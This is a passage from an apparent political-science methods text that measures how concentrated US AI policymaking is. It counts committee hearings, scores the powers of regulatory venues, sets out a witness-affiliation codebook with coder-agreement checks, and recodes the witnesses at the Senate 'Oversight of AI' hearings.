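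Boydstun, Bevan and Thomas (2014), in *The Importance of Attention Diversity and How to Measure It*, compared entropy and the Herfindahl index, along with a normalised version of each, in simulations and on three real datasets. They preferred entropy because the Herfindahl measures are less sensitive and risk spurious findings. They mostly studied how one agenda divides among many issues, rather than how one issue divides among many committees, though they allow for other uses. Lewallen (2026), in *Big & rich*, writes that entropy has become the most common measure of diversity in this field, and proposes a new measure.

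The Herfindahl index is still worth reporting when studying a monopoly because it depends mostly on the leading venue's share of attention, which is what a claim of monopoly is about. If entropy rises while the Herfindahl index hardly changes, attention has spread to new venues but the leading venue still dominates.

Normalised entropy divides entropy by its highest possible value, the logarithm of the number of venues, so that it runs from 0 to 1. The researcher has to decide which venues could have taken part. Counting only the four active committees gives the invented example a score of 0.88, which looks very even. EESI (2025), an institute that follows environmental policy, lists 22 standing and select committees in the House and 20 in the Senate. Counting all 42 lowers the score to 0.32. The larger count is the better choice here because committees that stay away are part of the evidence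 for a monopoly. However, it leaves out joint committees, one of which held an AI hearing in 2024.

### How far AI hearings have spread in Congress

BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, wrote in October 2025 that "almost every committee" was holding hearings on AI, but gave no count. Its overview of committee jurisdictions names 12 of the 42 committees, six in each chamber. A lobbying firm also has a commercial interest in presenting Congress as hard to navigate, so the claim needs an independent check.

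Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 18 witnesses at AI-related congressional hearings in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. It also sorted the witnesses from 2017 to 2025 by subject and chamber, and the figures in its chart add up to 283 in the House and 139 in the Senate. Of these, 113 (27 per cent) were classed under general AI governance and 74 under national security and defence. AI hearings therefore cover many subjects, but the figures do not show how many committees held them, since one committee can cover several subjects.

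*Hearings*, an unofficial and incomplete list, gives the committee for 24 of its 25 AI hearings, which run from May 2025 to April 2026. House Education and Workforce held six of the 24, House Energy and Commerce five, and Senate Commerce three. House Science and Senate Judiciary held two each, and six more committees held one each.

Other sources name the committees that held eight hearings missing from the list. R Street Institute describes three House hearings from April to June 2025 at which one of its analysts testified, held by the Science, Energy and Commerce, and Oversight committees. The Science Committee Democrats' *Hearings* page adds a December 2025 hearing on the Genesis Mission, a federal science initiative. Akin Gump adds one by House Judiciary, and K&L Gates adds one by Senate Armed Services and another by House Oversight. Freshfields' *AI on the Hill*, a law firm's review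 of spring 2025, adds one by House Education and Workforce.

The table applies the formulas to these counts and to Stanford HAI's figures for AI laws enacted by the states.

| Data | Active venues | Herfindahl index | Effective number (Herfindahl) | Effective number (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 4 | 0.34 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 24 AI hearings, by full committee | 11 | 0.15 | 6.9 | 8.5 |
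| The same 24, by subcommittee | 20 | 0.06 | 18.0 | 19.0 |
| 32 AI hearings, with the eight additions | 13 | 0.13 | 7.9 | 9.8 |
| 416 state AI laws, 2016–2025 | 48 | 0.05 | 20.8 | 31.6 |

No committee comes close to controlling AI hearings as a whole. Adding the eight missing hearings changes the result only modestly. Switching from full committees to subcommittees changes it far more, because the six hearings by House Education and Workforce are then split among five separate units. Subcommittees of one committee share its jurisdiction, so the full committee is the safer unit for testing for a monopoly. The researcher has to use the same unit throughout the series.

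Counting the committees by date tests BGR's claim. These sources document AI hearings by ten committees by the end of October 2025, or 24 per cent of the 42. Senate Foreign Relations, House Foreign Affairs and House Homeland Security first appear after that date, bringing the total to the 13 in the table. Two further hearings in 2026 raise it to 15, or 36 per cent. Senate Homeland Security held one of them, the "Rogue AI" hearing, in September. The Committee on House Administration held the other, which is documented in its *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*. The only witness was the director of the Research Service, and the subject was how her staff use AI, so the hearing adds a committee to the count but no scrutiny of developers.

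Fifteen is a minimum, because all the sources are partial. Ecological surveys miss rare species in the same way, and a formula by the statistician Anne Chao uses the numbers of species seen only once and only twice to estimate how many were missed. In the list of 32 hearings, seven committees appear once and one appears twice. The formula adds 7×6 / (2×2), or 10.5, to the 13 committees observed, which suggests about 24. This estimate is very sensitive to small changes in the counts. It would be 20 if two committees appeared twice and 34 if none did. The formula also assumes a random sample, which law firms' newsletters are not. BGR's claim may well be true if any mention of AI is enough, but nothing here supports it for hearings mainly about AI.

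A count of 11 or 15 committees can seem high without a comparison. EESI found that 11 of the 42 committees covered climate, energy or the environment in the first two months of 2025. Broad subjects routinely reach many committees, so the spread of AI hearings is weak evidence that an earlier monopoly has broken. Committees also vary in how many hearings they hold. According to Congressional Research Service figures, the House Agriculture Committee held 39 full committee hearings in 2015–2016 and three in 2019–2020, so the absence of a hearing on a subject would mean much less in the second period.

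All six Education and Workforce hearings on the list belong to one series on schools and workplaces, "Building an AI-Ready America". One chair's choice of theme was enough to make the committee the most active in Congress on AI by this measure, though the committee has little to do with how developers build or release models.

### Claiming an issue with hearings that have no bill

Jurisdiction rules restrict bills much more than hearings, so a committee chair can take up a new issue by holding a hearing on an aspect related to the committee's usual work, such as liability or exports. The hearing gives the staff knowledge and contacts and publicly links the committee to the issue. A member can then word a bill to fall within the committee's jurisdiction. If the committee receives the bill, the referral becomes a precedent for later bills.

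Talbert and colleagues tested this account on every committee hearing about drug abuse, nuclear power, pesticides and smoking from 1945 to 1986, and interviewed committee staff. They found that jurisdiction changed considerably over time, both in hearings on bills and in hearings without one. Hearings without a bill were particularly important when committees redefined an issue or encroached on another committee's territory. The pattern may be weaker for other issues, because the study covers only four and three of those were among the well-known defeats that shaped the original theory.

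It fits AI rather well so far, since none of the 25 AI hearings in the unofficial list has a bill number in its listed title. A count of recent AI hearings is therefore largely a count of claims and inquiries, and the effective numbers above mostly reflect these.

The clearest attempt to claim the issue was the "Oversight of AI" series, which a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach lists the first three hearings as "Rules for Artificial Intelligence", "Principles for Regulation" and "Legislating on Artificial Intelligence". The sequence suggests that the subcommittee was preparing to write law. But even if all six hearings had been held in 2023, they would have been only 21 per cent of the 28 AI hearings that Chamber of Progress counted that year.

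The claim seems to have succeeded only in part. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) contrasts the first of these hearings, where senators and witnesses discussed licensing and new regulators, with a Senate Commerce hearing two years later on winning the AI race. BGR describes Senate Commerce and House Energy and Commerce as the leading panels on consumer protection and innovation policy, and assigns copyright, deepfakes and liability to Judiciary. Liability could matter a great deal to developers, so Judiciary may still hold an important part of the issue. Control of the Senate also passed to the other party in January 2025, which brought in new committee chairs, and the shift may reflect their different priorities more than a contest over jurisdiction.

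A dataset should therefore record whether each hearing had a bill attached and which committee later received any bill that came out of it. A third code would be useful for hearings that prepare a specific bill. For example, Akin Gump reports that Darrell Issa, who chairs a House Judiciary subcommittee, called a September 2025 hearing on overriding state AI laws "perhaps the last" before a markup. That hearing had more legislative weight than a general inquiry.

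### Writing and blocking laws

A hearing can embarrass a company or an agency, but its force depends mostly on what Congress might do next. If nobody expects a law or a budget cut to follow, the target can wait for the attention to pass. Freshfields counted six significant AI hearings in about a month of spring 2025, but noted that Congress was not yet moving legislation. The firm also notes that the House Select Committee on China exists mainly to investigate. That committee recommended tighter export controls on advanced chips, but it needs others to turn its recommendations into law.

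The fight over state AI laws shows that a hearing count is a poor measure of authority. In mid-May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee included a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules in its part of a budget package. The moratorium would have shut all 50 state legislatures out of much of the issue, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. A table of hearings leaves out both the committee's decision and the Senate's vote, though they were probably the two most important decisions about AI venues that Congress made that year.

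A second table should therefore track bills, with columns for referral, markup, committee approval, floor votes and enactment. According to BGR, members of the current Congress had introduced more than 100 AI bills by October 2025. The main one to pass was the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images posted without consent, including deepfakes. It binds online platforms and does not regulate how developers train or test frontier models. The table would have had many entries on frontier AI in its first columns and almost none in the last.

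The venue count also needs a column for blocking, because a committee chair who refuses to schedule a bill can protect an industry without holding any hearings. A committee with few AI hearings and many AI bills waiting could be the strongest venue in Congress or just a busy one. To find out, the researcher would have to look at which bills it let through.

### Venues outside Congress

With so little federal law, other institutions have room to act, and they differ greatly in what they can do to a developer. The table scores a selection of them by the powers they hold over frontier developers, using a simple scale:

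- 0: the venue can discuss, advise or seek voluntary cooperation.
- 1: it can force developers to hand over information.
- 2: it can penalise developers or restrict them under laws that apply more widely.
- 3: it can enforce duties written specifically for developers of the most capable or general-purpose models.

| Venue | Dated example | Main power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | AI hearings without bills, 2025–2026 | Questioning witnesses | 0 |
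| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | New name and mandate, June 2025 | Voluntary testing agreements | 0 |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Orders to seven companies, September 2025 | Demanding information, enforcing consumer law | 2 |
| Courts | Chatbot lawsuits, 2025 | Awarding damages, striking down laws | 2 |
| California | SB 53, September 2025 | Requiring safety disclosures | 3 |
| Texas | HB 149, in effect January 2026 | Banning certain uses | 2 |
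| New York City Council | Hearing, October 2026 | Questioning companies | 0 |
| European Union | Duties since August 2025 | Enforcing rules on general-purpose models | 3 |
| International talks | Paris summit, February 2025 | Joint declarations | 0 |

Federal agencies span most of the scale. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, can evaluate models only if their developers agree, and R Street Institute notes that Congress has not yet settled the center's formal powers. The FTC has much more leverage. In September 2025 it issued orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and xAI, asking how their chatbots affect children and teenagers. Such an investigation is scored on the agency's power to compel answers and punish violations, but it creates no new duty until the agency finds and proves a violation.

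Stanford HAI counted 58 federal AI-related regulations in 2025, including executive orders. The Executive Office of the President issued 28 of them (48 per cent). If each regulation had a single source, that share alone implies a Herfindahl index of at least 0.23 and an effective number of venues no higher than 4.3. Federal executive action on AI is thus far more concentrated than AI hearings. But many of the orders direct other agencies and impose nothing on developers, so the share is a better measure of who sets the agenda than of who can bind a company.

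Stanford HAI's tracker lists 150 AI-related laws passed by state legislatures in 2025, up from fewer than ten in 2020. California passed 62 of the 416 since 2016, followed by Maryland with 28, while Missouri and Rhode Island passed none. The tracker includes only laws whose final text contains "artificial intelligence", and it covers every use of AI. Few of these laws directly regulate frontier developers. One exception is California's SB 53, which requires developers of large models to disclose safety protocols and incidents, and protects whistleblowers. Texas removed most duties on private companies from its AI law before passing it, but kept bans on uses such as inciting harm.

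The European Union also has rules written for these developers. Since 2 August 2025, its AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to make disclosures and to assess and reduce the risk from any models that pose systemic risk. The European Commission can enforce these duties with fines from 2 August 2026. A code of practice published in July 2025 helps companies comply, but it is voluntary. An accord that companies sign with a government likewise scores 0 if it carries no legal penalties, however prominent the signatories.

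City councils and international meetings can attract plenty of attention without binding anyone. The New York City Council questioned four large developers in October 2026, but it can't license a model. At the Paris summit, 60 countries signed a declaration on AI, while the United States and Britain declined. The declaration didn't change any developer's legal duties.

Each score needs a date, because these powers change quickly. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued export controls that covered the weights (the numerical values a model learns in training) of some advanced closed models. That rule would have scored a 3, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May. In mid-2025 the R Street Institute described New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier models, as awaiting the governor's decision. A Mondaq article of April 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI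 Models*, gives 1 January 2027 as the date the act takes effect, when New York State's score moves from 0 to 3.

### Weighting venues by what they can enforce

Weighting committees by their authority over AI lowers the effective number of venues for the hearings. By BGR's description of jurisdictions, four of the 11 committees in the original list have authority over AI standards, liability or consumer protection: House Energy and Commerce (5 hearings), Senate Commerce (3), House Science (2) and Senate Judiciary (2). Together they held 12 of the 24 hearings. If only these committees count, the effective number drops from 6.9 to 3.4. If the other seven each keep a quarter of their weight, it is 5.0. The strict version excludes House Education and Workforce, which held the most hearings.

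The same method works across the nine venues in the inventory. Each venue's score, divided by the total of all the scores, replaces its share in the Herfindahl formula. If the nine venues count equally, their effective number is nine. Weighting them by score leaves five venues, with weights of 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3, and an effective number of 4.8. If only duties written for the developers of these models count, only California and the European Union remain.

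Any such scale is partly arbitrary, since a 3 isn't necessarily worth one and a half times a 2. Changing the scores from 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 3 and 9 lowers the effective number of venues from 4.8 to 3.9. Two people should score the venues separately, and researchers should report results for more than one scale. The number of venues that score 3 is the most robust figure because it requires no arithmetic on the scores.

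The scale also does not measure unused power. Congress scores 0 for its hearings, but it could pass a national law that overrides every state. If it did so and imposed binding duties on frontier developers, California and Texas would drop to 0 and Congress would rise to 3. The effective number would fall from 4.8 to 3.8, or from 3.9 to 2.9 within the United States alone. R Street Institute favours some federal override because it thinks conflicting state rules burden interstate commerce and weaken American companies against China. Even if that argument is right, a national rule would leave critics with fewer places to take their case. Whether that amounted to a monopoly would depend on how open Congress and the responsible agency were.

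The dataset should have a separate column for attempts to close other venues, since a defender of a monopoly would have reason to make them. These attempts continued after the Senate's July 2025 vote. In October the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, asked for legal theories that would let it override state and local AI rules. In December the White House ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and linked some federal funding to whether states held back from regulating AI. A simple count would include both agencies as newly active venues and make AI policy look more open, although each was trying to reduce the number of venues that could regulate developers.

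## Coding witnesses by affiliation

A committee can hold many hearings on AI and still hear from the same kinds of people each time. Venue counts don't show this, so measuring a policy monopoly also requires recording who testified. Witness affiliation is the kind of organisation a coder records a witness as representing.

Affiliation is only a rough guide to what a witness will say. *How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You) uses affiliation because committees can easily see it when they choose witnesses, whereas ideology is hard to establish. Committee chairs have the final say over invitations, though since 1970 congressional rules have let the minority party call its own witnesses on at least one day of each hearing. A dataset should note which party invited each witness wherever that is public.

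### A codebook for AI witnesses

The codebook below has 13 codes. The last column gives the nearest of the 18 types that Ban and colleagues use, so researchers can compare AI hearings with the historical record. The codebook divides companies and research organisations more finely than those types do, because claims about frontier AI depend on those divisions.

| Code | Who belongs | Nearest historical type |
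|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Staff of a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, whatever its legal form | Corporation |
| Other technology company | Makers of chips, cloud services, smaller models and applications | Corporation |
| Safeguard vendor | Companies whose main product detects, tests for or limits harm from AI | Corporation |
| Other business | Publishers, banks, farms, hospitals and similar | Corporation, agriculture, healthcare |
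| Trade association | Groups whose members are companies | Trade association |
| University | Teaching and research staff | Think tank and university |
| Think tank | Policy research organisations, including those inside a university | Think tank and university |
| Advocacy or membership group | Campaigns, charities, professional and religious bodies | Nonprofit, membership association, religious |
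| Labour union | Unions and their federations | Labour union |
| Federal official | Staff of executive agencies | Bureaucrat |
| Congress | Members, and staff of bodies such as the Congressional Research Service | Congressional |
| Other government | State, local, tribal and foreign officials | State and local government, Native American, international |
| No current organisation | Private individuals, including former employees with no new employer | Citizen |

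Each witness's code is based on their main employer on the day of the hearing. The committee's description of the witness goes in a separate column because it can differ from that affiliation. For a September 2024 hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists Margaret Mitchell only as a former research scientist at Google. At the time, she was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so she belongs under "other technology company".

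Some witnesses hold two posts at once. When Yann LeCun appeared before the Senate Intelligence Committee in September 2023, Tech Policy Press listed him as both a vice president of Meta and a professor at New York University. A current paid post at an AI company should determine the code, with the other post recorded in a second column. This rule biases the results towards industry influence, so analysts should also run their calculations using the academic post as the main code. If neither post is at a company, the first one listed should determine the code. Benjamin Jensen, a witness at the same hearing who was listed as a CSIS fellow and a professor at a Marine Corps school, would be coded as "think tank".

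Shares, advisory roles and companies founded in the past belong in an "interests" column and do not change the code. The word "founder" can mislead, because the organization founded may not be a company. The law firm Gibson Dunn's summary, *Senate Judiciary Committee Seeks Guidance on Effective AI Regulation*, describes Yoshua Bengio as the founder of Mila. Mila is a research institute in Quebec, so he belongs under "university".

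Former employees take the code of their current organisation, or "no current organisation" if they have none. Another column records their former employer and the year they left. Both witnesses at a September 2025 hearing on whether Meta had buried research on child safety were former Meta researchers, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2025). Coding them as Meta would make it look as if the company had supplied every witness at a hearing based on allegations against it.

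A trade association needs its own code and a note of its industry. The News Media Alliance, for example, represents publishers, who disagree with AI developers over the use of their articles, so counting it under "industry" would group opponents together. For general business groups, the coder should check whether any frontier developer was a member at the time. Lawyers and lobbyists who appear for a client take the client's code.

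Think tanks that take money from AI companies stay under "think tank", since funding does not make their staff company employees. Coders should record the funder, the amount and the year, and keep "no company funding" separate from "funding not disclosed". Researchers can then recalculate the results with heavily funded organisations counted as industry. Any cut-off, such as 20 per cent of annual income, is arbitrary, so it is better to report results for two or three cut-offs.

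Start-ups selling safeguards get a separate code because their interests can differ from those of large developers. A law requiring deepfake detection, for example, would cost some AI companies money and bring customers to others. Some firms sell both generative AI and safeguards. Resemble AI sells synthetic voices and software that detects them, so the coder should mark it as borderline.

The list of frontier developers also needs a date and a written criterion. Microsoft is a hard case for 2023, when it was OpenAI's main investor and sold access to OpenAI's models. The worked example below codes Microsoft as "other technology company" and again marks the code as borderline.

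### Measuring whether two coders agree

Two people should code the same sample of witnesses separately before anyone codes the full list. The percentage on which they agree is too generous a measure, because some of their answers would match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 witnesses works for a company. Both answer yes for 35 witnesses and no for 45. Only the first coder answers yes for another 12, and only the second does for the remaining 8. They agree on 80 of the 100, so observed agreement is 0.80.

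In total, the first coder answered yes 47 times and the second 43 times. If they had assigned these answers at random, they would both have answered yes for 0.47 × 0.43 = 0.20 of the witnesses and no for 0.53 × 0.57 = 0.30. Expected agreement is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. By a common convention, 0.8 is reliable and about 0.67 is the minimum for tentative conclusions, so these coders need clearer rules.

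Two coders who disagree on 20 witnesses should read through those cases before changing the codebook. If 15 of them are former employees, the rule for former employees is at fault and the rest of the codebook may be fine. After rewriting the rule, the coders need to test it on a new sample, because they remember the answers from the old one. They should also check agreement for each code, because overall agreement can be high even when they almost never assign a rare code to the same witnesses.

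Small samples give very imprecise estimates of kappa. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the kappa of 0.60 runs from about 0.44 to 0.76. With the same pattern of answers for only 21 witnesses, it would run from about 0.25 to 0.94. A researcher studying a short series of hearings should therefore test the codebook on a larger set first.

High agreement between coders doesn't guarantee correct codes. Two coders who relied on the committee's description of Mitchell would agree, wrongly, that she had no current employer.

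### Who testified before AI

Ban and colleagues provide the best baseline. They collected records of 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. To classify the witnesses, they took more than a million organisation names from lobbying records, lists of political donors and other directories, and gave each organisation a type. They then matched the names to the witness records with software and extensive manual cleaning. About 3 per cent of the witnesses had no recorded affiliation, so the shares below are based on the other 732,021.

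| Group | Types and their shares of witnesses | Group total |
|---|---|---|
| Federal bureaucrats | Bureaucrats 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Business | Corporations 8.9%, trade associations 6.5%, agriculture 1.6% | 17.0% |
| State and local | State and local government 10.6%, schools 1.1% | 11.6% |
| Congress | Members, staff and support agencies 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Membership associations | Membership associations 9.4% | 9.4% |
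| Research | Think tanks and universities 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Nonprofits | Nonprofits 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Labour | Labour unions 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Other | Citizens 2.8%, healthcare 1.7%, lawyers and lobbyists 1.3%, Native American 1.2%, judicial 0.9%, religious 0.6%, international 0.4% | 8.9% |

These are shares of all witnesses, and they can differ a lot from the average share per hearing. Suppose one hearing has two witnesses, both federal officials, and another has 18, two of them officials. Officials are 4 of the 20 witnesses, or 20 per cent, but their average share per hearing is 56 per cent. In the House hearings that Ban and colleagues classed as legislative, bureaucrats averaged 34.8 per cent of the panel, well above their 25 per cent share of all witnesses. The two figures cover different sets of hearings, but panel size probably explains part of the gap, since bureaucrats' share falls by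 about one percentage point with each additional witness. A study of AI hearings has to calculate its shares the same way as the baseline it compares them with.

Committees also call different witnesses at different stages. Ban and colleagues compared House hearings on a specific bill with other House hearings, adjusting for committee, subject and period. Hearings on a bill had about two more witnesses and a wider mix of types. The share of witnesses was 7.6 percentage points lower for bureaucrats, 1.9 points lower for think tanks and universities, and 1.6 points lower for corporations. It was 3.1 points higher for membership associations, 1.9 points higher for trade associations and 0.6 points higher for labour unions.

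Their explanation is that a committee exploring a subject wants analysis, while a committee with a bill wants to know which groups will support or oppose it. Recent AI hearings have mostly had no bill attached, so somewhat fewer witnesses from unions and membership groups is normal at this stage. But the historical differences are only a few points, too small to explain a near absence of these groups.

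Bureaucrats' share of witnesses was 2.6 percentage points lower when the House majority and the president belonged to different parties, while the share from think tanks and universities was about two points higher. The drop in bureaucrats occurred mainly on subjects that the president emphasised in State of the Union speeches. A change of government can therefore alter a witness list without any change in who controls the issue.

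Losing expert staff can also change which witnesses a committee calls. In 1995 the new Republican majority in the House abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science and technology, and cut committee staff. Ban and colleagues compared the two committees that had relied on the office most, House Science and House Energy and Commerce, with the others. In the first Congress after the cut, the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities fell by 4.6 percentage points relative to other committees, rather than rising to fill the gap. It was still 3.7 points lower two Congresses later. These are large effects, since the average share before the reform was 7.3 per cent. Both committees now hold AI hearings, and if few researchers testify, the reason could be a shortage of staff to find them.

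### Academics and new issues

Academics have a further reason to appear at early AI hearings. Dye argues in *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty* that think tanks and agencies need policymakers to use their work, so they work on subjects that already have political attention. Universities reward original research whether or not a politician wants it. When an issue first reaches Congress, academics may therefore be among the few people who have studied it. Other experts study it later and present their findings in a form that staff can use more easily.

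Dye tested this on hearings from 1969 to 2021. He measured an issue's novelty in three ways, comparing the published summary of each hearing with earlier summaries on the same broad topic. He counted words that had never appeared before, used a language model to estimate how far the meaning had moved from that of hearings in the previous five Congresses, and measured how often earlier summaries had used the same words.

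On all three measures, academics made up a larger share of the panel when the subject was newer. On the measure of meaning, the odds of an academic witness were about 43 per cent higher at a fairly unfamiliar hearing than at a fairly familiar one, after adjusting for other factors. An increase of that size would raise academics' share of a panel from 4 to 5.6 per cent, or from 20 to 26 per cent. Think tanks and federal agencies made up smaller shares at hearings on newer subjects.

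The main weakness is that a technical subject may lead to both unusual words and academic witnesses. A hearing on gene editing would have both even if Congress had often discussed the subject in ordinary language. The measure of meaning reduces this problem but does not remove it. The data also end before ChatGPT, so the study makes a prediction about AI but does not test it.

Universities and think tanks have separate codes because of Dye's results. In the combined category that Ban and colleagues use, a fall in academics and a rise in think tanks would cancel out. Dye's results also suggest that a fall in academics' share of AI witnesses over several years could look like the debate closing to outsiders when the issue is simply getting older. The fall would be better evidence of closure if company witnesses, rather than critics from other organisations, took the academics' places.

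His narrow definition of an academic covers only researchers at American universities with the highest level of research activity, and treats a professor who is also a dean as an administrator. Academics in this sense appeared at 21 per cent of hearings and averaged 18 per cent of the panel when they did, which works out at just under 4 per cent of the panel across all hearings. Bengio would not count, because his university is in Canada. Comparing AI hearings with this baseline requires applying the same exclusions.

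### Labour and business over a century

A longer record suggests that business has usually had more witnesses than its organised opponents. *Labor and Business at Congressional Hearings, 1877–1990* (Hulden 2019) examines 941,302 witness appearances. Companies and trade associations were the largest group from outside government and the political parties. Labour made just over 2 per cent of all appearances, close to the 2.3 per cent that Ban and colleagues found for a later period.

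Unions did better at hearings on work and jobs, especially from about 1934 to 1969, when they had a strong alliance with the Democrats. Even there, business witnesses outnumbered labour witnesses two to one before the House Ways and Means Committee. A business majority is therefore normal on many subjects and can't by itself identify a monopoly. Unions also had real political power in those decades, despite being outnumbered as witnesses.

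Hulden could assign only about 40 per cent of witnesses to a category, partly because she had not tried to identify churches, charities and other public-interest groups. Labour accounted for just over 2 per cent of all appearances but about 5 per cent of those she could classify, so the choice of denominator matters a great deal. She sorted organisations by keyword and then checked the results by hand. Keywords alone would have put the railroad brotherhoods, which were unions, among the companies because of the word "railroad". Searching organisations' names for "AI" would likewise misclassify campaign groups and research institutes as companies.

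She also notes that committees sometimes summon witnesses to criticise them, as they did with union leaders in corruption inquiries and with industrialists in investigations of employers. An AI dataset should have a column for hearings that investigate a witness's own organisation, because a chief executive answering for an accident has a different kind of access from one invited to help draft a law.

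### Leach's study of the "Oversight of AI" hearings

Rachel Leach's 2026 study covers the six "Oversight of AI" hearings described earlier, which produced about 15 hours of testimony. She first made a table of the witnesses, their affiliations and the organised interests they belonged to. She then read the transcripts for recurring stories about AI, coding passages of one to six lines and writing memos on participants' shared understandings. Her approach draws on Steven Lukes's work on power exercised by shaping what people think their interests are, and on Langdon Winner's work on how ideas about technology affect its governance. In policy monopoly theory's terms, she was studying the policy image.

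The first of the three themes Leach identified is that AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of tools that might one day help with climate change and cancer, and said that current systems could not do this. Leach argues that senators tended to drop such qualifications. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Leach thinks such large promises make present harms, such as scams aimed at older people, seem worth accepting.

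The second theme is that nobody can stop AI. William Dally of the chip designer Nvidia said the genie was "already out of the bottle". Blumenthal told the second hearing that he did not expect a pause in AI development, although two of that day's three witnesses, Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a public letter calling for one.

Leach calls the third theme AI nationalism, the belief that American companies are building technology that advances the country's values and interests. Rijul Gupta, head of the start-up Deep Media, warned against copying China's state-driven rules. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses rather than the technology itself. Leach points out that the industry witnesses' arguments conflict, because they described AI as both unstoppable and easily stalled by strict rules.

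The quotations show that companies and senators shared these ideas, but they are weaker evidence for Leach's claim that the companies supplied them. Senator Cory Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing, two hearings before Dally did. The largest estimate of AI's benefits, at least $14 quadrillion, came from Russell, whom her table labels only as an academic. Senators and companies could both have taken such ideas from wider American thinking about technology, which Leach herself discusses.

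She also gives representative examples without counting how many witnesses expressed or disputed each theme, so readers can't tell how common each one was. She did the coding alone, so there is no agreement score. Some testimony departed from the favourable image. Altman told the first hearing that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", and participants there discussed licensing and new regulators. A larger study could keep her three themes, have two people code every statement for and against each one, and compare the results by affiliation.

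### Recoding the 21 witnesses

She writes in her introduction that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". Whether that is right depends on the coding rule. She gives two totals for participants, 16 and 21, but only 21 matches her appendix, which lists three witnesses for each of the first three hearings and four for each of the last three. No combination of whole hearings adds up to 16, so 21 is the figure to use.

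The table below counts the witnesses in her appendix under several rules. The fourth column leaves out the sessions on journalism and election deepfakes, which probably don't meet the earlier inclusion rule for frontier models. That leaves four hearings and 13 witnesses.

| Rule | Witnesses | Share of 21 | In the four frontier hearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic | 2 | 10% | 2 of 13 (15%) |
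| Leach labels them only as tech industry | 8 | 38% | 5 of 13 (38%) |
| Current employer is a tech company, under the codebook | 9 | 43% | 6 of 13 (46%) |
| Leach gives them any current tech label | 11 | 52% | 8 of 13 (62%) |
| The same, plus those she labels as formerly tech | 13 | 62% | 10 of 13 (77%) |

Eight witnesses, or 38 per cent, have the technology industry as their only listed interest. This is a cautious estimate of the share of seats that went to people speaking for technology companies. The eight are Altman, Montgomery, Dally, Gupta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Brad Smith of Microsoft and the heads of two more start-ups, Resemble AI and Reality Defender.

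Three of the eight run companies that sell deepfake detection, and all three testified at the session on election deepfakes. Excluding them leaves developers and large suppliers with five of the 21 seats, or 24 per cent, which is the better figure for judging whether big AI companies dominated the series.

Counting any current tech label gives 11 witnesses, or 52 per cent. This broader measure includes everyone with a present tie to the industry. It adds Mitchell, Bengio and Gary Marcus, whom the appendix lists as an emeritus professor at New York University. The codebook would add only Mitchell, giving 43 per cent, because the posts listed for Bengio and Marcus are academic. Their industry ties would go in the "interests" column. A reader could report the 52 per cent as an industry majority, although two of the 11 came as professors.

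Adding former employees raises the share to 62 per cent. This figure is useful for studying whether witnesses shared a career background in the industry, but it would be a poor measure of how many spoke for the industry. It adds William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, and Helen Toner, who worked at a research centre at Georgetown University and had earlier served on OpenAI's board. *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety, transparency* reports that Toner asked senators for transparency requirements and that the former company officials at that hearing urged Congress to pass legislation to protect society.

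Even the 62 per cent depends on how thoroughly the coder checks each witness's career. Leach labels David Evan Harris as an academic formerly in civil society, but according to the same news report he is also a former member of Meta's responsible AI team. Including him raises the count to 14 of 21, or 67 per cent, and to 11 of 13 in the frontier hearings. But he is especially unsuitable to count as a voice for industry, because at the hearing he accused technology lobbyists of trying to kill or weaken the regulation that their chief executives had publicly requested.

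The narrowest measure, 10 per cent, is the share of seats that went to the leaders of two specialist frontier developers. It would rise to 14 per cent if Microsoft counted as a frontier developer. It can't measure how much those two witnesses mattered, since senators may remember one well-known chief executive better than several professors.

"Overwhelmingly" is therefore too strong for the whole series if it refers to current employees. It fits the four frontier hearings better, but only if former employees are included, and some of them appeared in order to criticise the companies.

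The choice of codes affects measures of concentration in the same way. Under the codebook, the 21 witnesses fall into ten groups, the largest of which is universities, with five witnesses. The effective number of groups, calculated as for committees, is 7.0. Merging frontier developers, other technology companies and safeguard vendors into one group of nine lowers that number to 3.8. An analyst should decide which groups to merge before seeing the result, and publish both figures.

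Business was still prominent compared with the historical baseline. Under Ban and colleagues' categories, the eight tech witnesses, two media trade associations and the head of the publisher Condé Nast make 11 business witnesses out of 21, or 52 per cent, against 17 per cent in the long record. Counting Mitchell as business would raise the share to 57 per cent. No federal official testified at any of the six hearings, although bureaucrats are a quarter of witnesses historically. A likely reason is that no federal agency was in charge of AI. Divided government can't explain the absence, because the president and the Senate majority belonged to the same party at the time.

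The gap between 52 and 17 per cent is too large for the absence of a bill to explain, but the baseline includes decades of hearings on defence, veterans and foreign affairs, where officials dominate the witness lists. A fairer comparison would use early hearings on other new commercial technologies, such as the internet in the 1990s, before the same committee and without a bill. If business supplied half of those witnesses too, the "Oversight of AI" panels would be typical of hearings on a new industry.

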